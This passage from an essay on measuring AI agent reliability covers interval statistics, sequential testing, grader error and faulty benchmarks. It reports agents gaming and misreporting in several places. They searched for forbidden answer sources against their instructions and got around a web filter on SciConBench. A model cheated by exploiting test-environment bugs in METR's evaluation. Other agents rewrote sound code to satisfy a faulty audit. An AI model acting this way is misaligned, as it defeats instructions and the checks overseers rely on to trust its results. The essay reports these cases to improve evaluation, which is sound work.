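A *confidence interval* shows how precisely a test has measured the pass rate. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that, over many tests, captures the true rate about 95 percent of the time. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which for an observed pass rate *p* in *n* runs is

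(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

He then allows three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85 percent, the verdicts look like this:

| Runs | Passes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
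| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% | fail |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

The last three rows have the same observed rate and differ only in the amount of evidence. Even with 200 runs, an agent with a true pass rate of 90 percent reaches the necessary 180 passes only slightly more than half the time, and most of the remaining tests are inconclusive. A laboratory should decide beforehand how to handle an inconclusive result, for example by doing more runs or continuing to use the old version.

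An agent that completes 20 runs without a failure could still fail about one time in seven. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *f* is 13.9 percent. That value is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1 percent. In general, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

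### Stopping early

A hundred runs seem wasteful if the first ten all fail. But a tester who recalculates an ordinary interval after every run, and stops as soon as the verdict is favourable, gives a bad agent many chances to look good. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows for a look after every run. For the same 90 and 80 percent, it works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
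2. After a pass, multiply the score by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After a failure, multiply it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
3. If the score is at or below 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, accept the agent.
4. If the score is at or above 0.90/0.05, or 18, reject the agent.
5. Otherwise, do another run and return to step 2.

The score is the probability of the results so far if the agent passes 80 percent of runs, divided by their probability if it passes 90 percent. Twenty straight passes lower the score to 0.095, and the agent is accepted. Five straight failures raise it to 32, and the agent is rejected. Four straight failures raise it only to 16, which is not enough to reject the agent.

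Mixed results prolong the test, since it takes about six passes to offset one failure. An agent with one failure needs 25 passes for acceptance, and an agent with two needs 31. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs if the true pass rate is either 90 or 80 percent, roughly half as many as the fixed test. Agents with a true rate of about 85 percent take longest, averaging around 80 runs. Some tests last far longer, so the laboratory should set a maximum number of runs and call the result inconclusive if the test reaches it.

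All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the pass rate stays the same. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store and reuse answers to identical requests, which makes repeated runs look more consistent than they are. A provider may also update the model during a test.

### At least once, or every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with either *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all of them do. If an agent passes a task 90 percent of the time, eight independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, but the probability that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

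Pass@k is the relevant measure if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer with reliable tests can let an agent try eight times and keep the version that works. The biologist can't do this with eight gene lists, because she doesn't know which one is right. She uses whatever list she gets, so the relevant measure for her is the pass rate of a single run. If she has eight experiments to analyse and needs every list to be right, the relevant measure is pass^8.

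The average pass rate over several tasks doesn't determine either measure. An agent could average 90 percent by passing every task nine times in ten, or by always passing nine tasks and never passing the tenth. The probability that it passes a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 0.43 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 53 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the last figure would have been about 0.5 percent.

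Raising an agent's observed pass rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If the agent passes 18 of 20 runs, this shortcut estimates pass^8 as 0.9^8, or 0.43. The unbiased estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of eight runs from the 20 that contain no failure, which is 0.35.

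Newer models still have this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on a general-assistant benchmark and a simulated customer-service desk. All of them often failed tasks that they solved in other runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were also sensitive to rewording of the instructions. If several people will write requests to the gene agent, testing it a hundred times with one wording will miss failures caused by other wordings.

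Other failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, gave agents three attempts at each task. In the "B-divert" category, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of tasks. In the "C-stop" category, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. When an agent fails the same task every time, more runs add nothing, and the tester should read the traces instead.

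### More runs or more tasks?

Suppose the gene agent passes case 5 in 95 of 100 runs. This is good evidence about case 5, but little evidence about how the agent handles a table with a weak dish or a missing sample. Runs of the same task form a statistical cluster, and treating them as if they came from separate tasks makes the result look more precise than it is.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error. If a tester draws *M* tasks at random from a larger population and runs each *N* times, the variance of the average pass rate is

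τ²/*M* + *q*/(*NM*),

where τ² is the variance of the true pass rates between tasks and *q* is the average variance of a single result within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, whose true pass rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The average pass rate was 48 percent, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, almost three times too small. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 20 tasks would have reduced the error only to about 7.1 points. Running 400 different tasks once each would have reduced it to about 2.5 points.

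So a tester who wants to know how the agent will do on future experiments should use many tasks and few runs of each. The tester can create these tasks by choosing past experiments at random and planting known changes in them. The nine pairwise cases are unsuitable because three of them have confounded processing days, presumably a far higher share than in the laboratory's real work, so the average pass rate across the nine doesn't reflect a realistic mix of experiments. More attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu note. The laboratory should judge each of the nine cases separately.

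NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, makes the same distinction. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, meaning performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, and NIST recommends that evaluators say which they are estimating. It also demonstrates a regression method that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of questions, but on one set they were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions.

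NIST tested the method on 22 language models answering questions, not on agents doing long tasks. A separate NIST draft from January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers agents and includes practices for analysing and reporting results. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against budget when choosing how many test items and trials to use. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

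When the laboratory compares two versions of the agent, it should run both on the same cases so that differences in case difficulty cancel out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with *McNemar's test*, which counts only the tasks that one version solves in every run and the other doesn't. Suppose the new version of the gene agent gains one such case and loses eight. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

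### What AgentAssay measured

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* applies these methods to agents and claims large savings, but its evidence is weak. It is a technical report by one independent researcher. The experiments covered five models and three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each. None of the tasks was scientific, and Bhardwaj did not test agents that take hundreds of steps.

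The main comparison used four of the models. Wald's test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78 percent fewer than the baseline, a fixed test of 100 runs. But every run in this comparison passed, so Wald's test always accepted the agent after the fewest runs possible. It needs more runs when an agent sometimes fails. For the 90 and 80 percent rates in the earlier example, the average saving is closer to half. Bhardwaj's worked example with these rates gives expected lengths of 52 and 34 runs, but his formulas give about 54 for both.

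A second claim is that *behavioural fingerprints* can detect changes that the pass rate misses. A fingerprint summarises each trace as a short list of numbers, such as how much text the agent wrote and which tools it used. Comparing fingerprints reportedly detected changes in behaviour 86 percent of the time, while tests of the pass rate detected none. However, the pass rate was 100 percent throughout, so there was no drop to detect. Bhardwaj also hadn't planted any faults, so the experiment can't separate real detections from false alarms. Fingerprints might provide a cheap early warning, but a gene agent that starts writing longer reports has not necessarily become less accurate.

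The largest reported saving, 100 percent, comes from analysing recorded traces instead of running the agent. This works for questions about past runs, such as which tools they used. It can't measure the pass rate of a version that has never run, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version still requires some live runs.

### Paying for the runs

Scientific agents cost far more than three cents a trial. For the slowest and most expensive of the biology agents that Shaked and Nagisetty tested, 100 runs of one case would take about 15 days if run one after another and use about 11 billion tokens. Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 100 runs of each of the gene agent's thirty cases would cost $15,000 to $45,000. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, report that evaluating several agents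 on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the engineers' work.

A laboratory with less money can begin with a coarser test, using Wald's method to distinguish a 90 percent pass rate from a 50 percent one. It accepts the agent on a case after four straight passes and rejects it after two straight failures. An agent with a 90 percent pass rate needs about six runs per case on average, or 180 for the thirty cases. The test catches cases that the agent gets wrong about half the time, but it often accepts the agent on cases it passes 80 percent of the time. The laboratory can save the longer test for the few cases where a failure would be most expensive, such as those with confounded processing days.

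If a test has thirty cases, each with a 5 percent risk of a false rejection, a sound agent has a 79 percent chance of at least one false rejection. Bhardwaj adjusts for this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence of failure on each case as the number of cases grows, and therefore more runs. Alternatively, the laboratory can follow each rejection with a larger test of that case alone, as long as it has fixed the rule for the second test beforehand.

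### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so serious that even a 99 percent pass rate is not good enough. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 the gene agent overwrites the only copy of the original sequencing files. A test of 100 runs has a 9.5 percent chance of revealing this failure. To show at 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 runs without such a failure. At 3.6 hours each, these would take more than a year if run one after another.

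Halving the tolerated failure rate doubles the number of runs needed. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation, showing that a system meets this target by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish the reliability demanded of life-critical software.

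Even when the required reliability is modest, a run of successes is weak evidence that an equally long one will follow. If a tester starts out considering every failure rate equally likely and then sees 300 runs without a failure, the chance that the next 300 will also have no failures is 301/601, or about one half. To be much more confident, the tester needs other evidence that the failure rate is low, such as knowledge of how the system works, which is hard to get for a language model.

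Averages make rare failures even harder to see. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as hard constraints, because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1 percent of the time would still score well on average. For the gene agent, the practical solution is to make the input files read-only, which takes minutes and removes the failure. 3,000 runs could only have put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

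### When the agent changes

A measured pass rate applies only to the configuration tested. Milletarì and Kundu's framework assumes that the model, the program around it and the environment stay fixed. The laboratory can control its own instructions and tools, but the company that provides the model may change it without notice. In an illustrative example from Bhardwaj, an agent sorts 93 percent of customer requests correctly on Monday but only 71 percent on Wednesday, after such an update. Monday's rate would be a poor guide to Wednesday's performance, however many runs it was based on. The environment can also change, for example when a gene database renames a column.

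To save runs after a change, Bhardwaj suggests starting Wald's test with a score based on earlier results instead of a score of 1. The stated error rates then hold only if the old and new pass rates are close. The test is supposed to find out whether they are, so a favourable starting score could help a worse version pass. After a change of model, it is safer to start again from 1.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when there has been no known change. A laboratory could record the exact model version with every result, repeat the full set of tests when that version changes, and run a few cases every week to catch changes it wasn't told about. The weekly runs would reveal only large drops in the pass rate. If the pass rate on a case fell from 90 to 50 percent, five runs of that case would include at least one failure 97 percent of the time. But five runs at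 the old rate would also include at least one failure 41 percent of the time, so after a single failure the laboratory should do more runs before concluding that the agent has got worse.

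## Can the tests and graders themselves be trusted?

A hundred runs measure an agent's pass rate only if the runs are graded correctly, and grading can go wrong in three ways. The test may reject sound work, for example when the grader accepts only current gene names and the agent's correct list uses older ones. It may accept bad work, for example when the grader doesn't check whether each gene went up or down. Or the agent may pass the test without doing the task, for example by copying its list from a published study of the same drug. More runs don't correct any of these errors, because they only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

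### Faulty tests in well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 real software bugs that Bjarnason and colleagues used to measure how much scores vary. It is called "Verified" because three engineers examined each of 1,699 candidate problems in a 2024 review. The agent gets a description of the bug and the unrepaired code. Its repair passes only if it satisfies hidden tests from the project's original fix.

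OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair without that function failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the original developer had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three.

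The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the problems the auditors checked. They picked problems that a good model often failed, where tests that reject sound work are most likely to be found. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more. The selection was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad work, because models tend to pass those.

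Some passes were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version. All three models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, presumably from their training data.

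In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, separately from the agents, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken lies between these two results. It could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

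The best models passed 80.3 percent of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks (about 69), explain some of these passes. The other 36 or more may be lucky guesses, or the faults may not have blocked every solution. Some may also be copies. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

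Tests with one exact answer have errors too. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The second figure may be higher partly because of problems added after 2024 or a broader definition of error. But a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer who spends less time can easily miss a wrong answer.

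Even a mechanical proof check depends on human judgement about whether the problem was translated correctly. For a newer set of 68 problems, Epoch AI uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. If a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a flawless proof of the mistranslated version would still pass. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch acknowledges that errors may exist.

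### Sound code changed to satisfy a faulty check

A faulty test does more damage when an agent uses it to guide its work. This happened during the development of HelixForge, the program that inserts artificial mutations into real sequencing data. Sequencing reads come from both strands of DNA, so a real mutation normally appears in reads from each. The developers added an audit to check that the inserted mutations did the same.

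According to the developers' account, included in Li and colleagues, an early version of this audit raised a false alarm because of downsampling (keeping only some of the reads). Small samples can easily look unbalanced by chance. If six reads with a mutation remain, all six will come from the same strand about once in 32 times. The agents responded by changing HelixForge's own code, although the fault was in the audit.

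Telling an agent to make a test pass encourages it to change its work rather than question the test. Suppose the tester shuffles the treatment labels in the gene agent's data in a way that keeps much of the drug's effect, and the agent correctly reports some genes. If the test counts these as false positives, the agent may tighten its thresholds until it lists no genes. It would then pass the test but miss real changes.

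### Passing without doing the task

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark of 9,214 medical questions drawn from Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of all the studies on a treatment. An agent has to search the web, weigh the studies and write a conclusion. The grader splits both the agent's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into single facts. It then calculates how many of the agent's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and how many of the experts' facts the agent covered. The final score, from 0 to 1, is high only if both results are high.

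The published reviews are on the web, and the agents searched for them. Jung writes that the agents did this even though the instructions forbade it, and that the team found out by reading their logs. The team could not have learned this from the scores alone.

The team then filtered the agents' web access to remove the reviews themselves, pages that mentioned Cochrane, and search results that appeared after the review. All eight systems scored lower with the filter, by 0.020 to 0.172. The best one, o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. GPT-5.1 scored 0.300 with filtered web access and 0.332 with no web access, so the web did not help it once the answers were removed.

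Jung and colleagues checked the filter by hand on 150 search results and pages. The filter removed every copy of the reviews and caught about 97 percent of all leaks. The leaks it missed were indirect, such as news reports about a review. About 7 percent of what it removed was harmless, so losing legitimate evidence may explain a small part of the drop in scores. One model later found an unfiltered route to a review, and the team had to close that route.

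In practice, a doctor would want an agent to find the Cochrane review. Finding it counts as an unearned pass only because the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent draws its own conclusion from the studies, as it would have to when no review exists.

When some passes are unearned, it can be impossible to say how capable the agent is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50 percent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate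 of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

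METR considers none of these numbers robust. Counting the cheating runs as failures probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding loopholes. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. All three figures also count any undetected cheating as success. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

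A laboratory deciding whether to use an agent has an easier choice than METR. It wants to know how often the agent will produce acceptable work, so it should count runs that break the contract as failures. It should still report those runs separately, because an agent that cheats in 10 percent of its runs needs a different remedy from one that chooses the wrong statistical test as often, and the cheating rate may change with the wording of the instructions.

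### Do model graders agree with experts?

Many of these verdicts come from another language model. To find out how good such a grader is, a tester has experts judge some of the same work and compares the labels. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but it can mislead. If an expert passes 90 of 100 runs and the grader passes all 100 without reading them, they agree on 90 percent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

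κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The careless grader would agree with the expert 90 percent of the time by chance, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Jung and colleagues had two doctors label facts from SciConBench, which took about six minutes per fact. The doctors judged whether a Cochrane review supported each fact, contradicted it or did neither, and they agreed on 69 percent of the facts (kappa 0.52). The model grader's labels matched one doctor's on 71 percent and the other's on 68 percent. On the simpler question of whether the agent had covered a given fact, the doctors agreed on 83 percent, and the grader's labels matched one doctor's on 89 percent and the other's on 82 percent.

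The grader therefore agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. That supports using it for averages over many questions, but it also means that any single label is quite uncertain, whether it comes from the grader or a doctor. The figures may slightly overstate the grader's agreement with the doctors, because the team chose it from several models and prompts using the same labelled facts.

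In other studies, agreement between model graders and experts varies widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often a model grader agreed with experts, and the rates ranged from 66 to 96 percent. Agreement also depends on which expert judgment is used as the reference. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning experiments, a grader's scores for experimental design had a correlation of 0.82 with one expert's scores and 0.58 with another's. The required correlation, set beforehand, was 0.70, so the grader would have passed if the study had used only the first expert.

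The experts should not know what the grader decided or which model did the work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) followed this rule with five experts, and its graders agreed with them about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Running a grader twice is a poor substitute for this comparison. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to human raters' scores. It also cites evidence that models favour their own writing. If the gene agent and its grader use the same model, the grader may accept the agent's mistakes for the same reason the agent made them.

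### What a biased grader does to a pass rate

Suppose the laboratory's grader passes 20 percent of bad runs and fails 5 percent of good ones. These rates are invented. The measured pass rate is then

measured = 0.95 × true + 0.20 × (1 − true).

| True pass rate | Good runs passed, per 100 runs | Bad runs passed, per 100 runs | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 10 | 57.5% |
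| 80% | 76 | 4 | 80% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 2 | 87.5% |
| 100% | 95 | 0 | 95% |

The grader's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out for an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent. These errors make weaker agents look better than they are and stronger agents look worse. They also shrink the measured gap between a 90 percent agent and an 80 percent one from 10 points to 7.5, and raise the number of runs needed to tell them apart from about 100 to about 200.

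It can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a new version of the gene agent does good work in only 75 percent of runs but writes such convincing reports that the grader passes half of its bad runs. Its measured rate is 84 percent, so it appears better than the old version, which scored 80 percent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the grader's errors with a formula from 1978:

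true = (measured − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate).

If the agent passes 175 of 200 runs, the measured rate is 87.5 percent and the corrected rate is (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 90 percent.

The laboratory must also estimate the two error rates, which adds uncertainty. Suppose experts labelled 40 good runs, of which the grader failed 2, and 40 bad runs, of which it passed 8. With the method Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95 percent interval for the true pass rate runs from about 80 to 100 percent. Running the agent ten times as often would narrow the interval only to about 83 to 100 percent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 labelled runs. When the pass rate is high, the false-fail rate matters most, so the experts should label more good runs than bad. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and then deciding how to divide the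 rest.

The correction works even if the mix of good and bad runs differs between the labelled set and the real test. It fails if the error rates change, as they did for the version with the convincing reports. The laboratory should therefore label some runs of each new version.

Few studies of scientific agents have enough labelled runs to estimate error rates precisely. In the check of AutoMat's grader, experts marked 25 runs as failures, and the grader passed none of them. With 95 percent confidence, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 11 percent.

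### Testing the tests

The easiest check is to run agents that ought to fail, such as programs that give the same answer every time without opening the data. On the nine pairwise cases, a program that always declines would pass four if the grader looks only at whether a gene list appeared. A program that always returns an empty list would pass two. Requiring a reason for declining and a full table of tested genes would stop most of these passes, though a program that always declines and gives confounded days as the reason would still pass the three cases where that reason is correct. The laboratory should report these scores next to the real agent's, because 44 percent is less impressive when a program that never opens the data can match it.

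It can also submit scripts with known faults, such as one that compares the two days, much as in mutation testing. If any of them passes a case meant to catch its fault, the case or the grader needs repair. This check finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

Expert solutions test for the opposite error, rejecting correct work, because they ought to pass. Jung and colleagues submitted the experts' conclusions to their grader and got a score of 0.95, so a perfect answer would probably lose about 0.05 to the grading alone. But a reference solution may not reveal a fault in tests that were built around it. The original developers' fixes pass all the tests in SWE-bench Verified, including the test that requires a function name nobody else could know. A better check uses a solution from someone who has seen only the task. For the gene agent, one analyst could use DESeq2 and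 another edgeR, which would take each of them a few hours per case.

To prevent unearned passes, the laboratory can keep the answer keys and grading program on a separate computer that receives only the agent's finished files. It cannot separate the model from answers learned in training, and an agent with web access may find answers that nobody knew were there. Planted changes avoid both problems because the laboratory can pick new genes for each test, so there are no existing answers to recall or look up.

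Holding cases back has a similar purpose. SciConBench gets new questions every month, and its main comparison was limited to 268 reviews from after the models' training data ended. But if the laboratory tries ten versions of the agent on the held-back cases and keeps the best, it has selected for those cases and needs new ones to measure that version. Fewer people also see held-back cases, so faults in them may take longer to find.

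Testers naturally investigate failures, but reading only the failures biases the measured pass rate upward. If an agent's true pass rate is 80 percent, the grader from the example fails 20 of 100 runs, including 4 good ones. If an expert overturns those 4, the measured rate rises to 84 percent, because the 4 bad runs that passed still count as passes. The laboratory should have someone read a random sample of passes as well. There may be too many long traces for people to read, and Chen and colleagues warn that the automated tools evaluators use for this also need evaluation.

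Finally, someone other than the agent should review the test harness, meaning the programs that set up the cases, run the agent and grade the results. Li and colleagues call for this because coding agents often help write the harness. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of the 286 flagged tasks. Other agents can do part of this work. In the same audit, agents and the supervising researcher found most of the problems the engineers did, but they marked fewer tasks as broken and noticed fewer tests that check too little. The gene agent has only thirty cases, so one biologist and one statistician could read them all.

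If a test is found to be faulty, the laboratory should repair it and regrade the stored runs of every earlier version of the agent. Otherwise, a version tested after the repair may look better than its predecessor only because the test has changed.

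## What cannot be specified before the work is done?

A laboratory can repair a faulty test if somebody knows what it should have checked, but in open research there may be nobody who knows. Suppose the biologist asks the gene agent how the drug works, instead of which genes respond to it. The first gene list might suggest that the drug changes how cells store fat. The sensible next step would then be to measure fats, which a contract about fold changes and false entries in a gene list doesn't cover. She couldn't have written better criteria at the start, because the right ones depend on what the first experiment finds.

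Acceptance criteria require someone to describe success before the work starts, but in open-ended research the question, the method and the standard of success can all change along the way.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research of this kind using what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then had the paper's own authors review the result like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

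They did this with two papers on machine learning. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can break a language model's stable styles of behaviour into separate traits, and control each trait by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from. For this paper, the agent had to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops, but not when the data change in harmless ways. It also had to explain why the detector depends on this kind of model.

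Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and open web access. It could delegate work to subagents and ask several AI tools for reviews. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft.

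The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the Personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. Neither fundamentally changed course after that, and both finished with more than half of the model credits unspent.

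Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would behave. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not. But nine expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen, and seven expected selective reporting, but the log review found no evidence of it. Much of a test suite built on these predictions would have targeted failures that the study did not find.

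Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have favoured their own approach. The Personas reviewer remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. One member of the core team co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, and some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced most of the same failures, so the first set-up probably doesn't fully explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

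### What the reviewers could judge

Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them unread. A script can detect this fault without an expert, but cutting a page would not have made either paper worth publishing.

The main objections concerned reasoning and originality. The TabPFN agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "proof by example". The conclusion wouldn't follow even if every experiment behind it were correct and every number in the text matched an output file. He also judged that the detector the agent recommended was either an existing published method or part of another one. A grader has to know the field well to recognise an existing idea when it is described differently.

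In the Personas paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words. The reviewer thought this measure might be circular. He also asked what anyone could do with the method, since by the paper's own account it was no better than an existing alternative in a fair comparison.

AI reviewers had found many of these flaws before the experts did. The TabPFN agent's review subagent noted that failures with six hand-designed statistics don't show that there is no advantage. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all about the same weight. The experts mainly added a judgement of which flaws were fatal.

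### When the question drifts

The TabPFN agent was asked for a detector but argued that one was impossible. According to its reviewer, the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". In both runs, the question shifted towards something the agent could answer.

The task may explain some of this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a paper, with no way to decline, may have encouraged the agents to write one about a negative result. That is why the gene agent's contract has a row for declining. Researchers also change their questions legitimately, and a well-supported proof that no detector can exist would have been a contribution.

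Twist and colleagues give Google's AI co-scientist as their example of such drift. But the abstract of the study they cite, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), describes a success. The researchers asked the system how certain pieces of DNA, which build their own virus-like shells, spread between species of bacteria. They had found the answer through years of experiments but had not yet published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses, matched their result. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* adds that the system took two days. Both accounts can be true, because a system can rank a correct hypothesis first and still produce others that miss the question. But the case is better evidence of success than of drift, and the TabPFN run is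 a clearer example of drift.

Twist and colleagues suggest recording which assumptions and constraints must stay fixed while the rest of a study changes. When the gene agent investigates how the drug works, a laboratory could fix the drug, cell type and dose, and let the agent choose whether to measure genes, fats or proteins. Someone who hasn't seen the plan could also read the final claim and write down the question it answers. If that question differs from the original, somebody should decide whether the change was justified.

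### Published methods are incomplete too

A specification taken from a published study may be incomplete. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to repeat the analyses in thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. For eleven of the papers, the public materials left open at least one choice in the steps leading to the reported number. Some papers omitted software versions or starting assumptions, and one omitted the number of bins used to divide its data.

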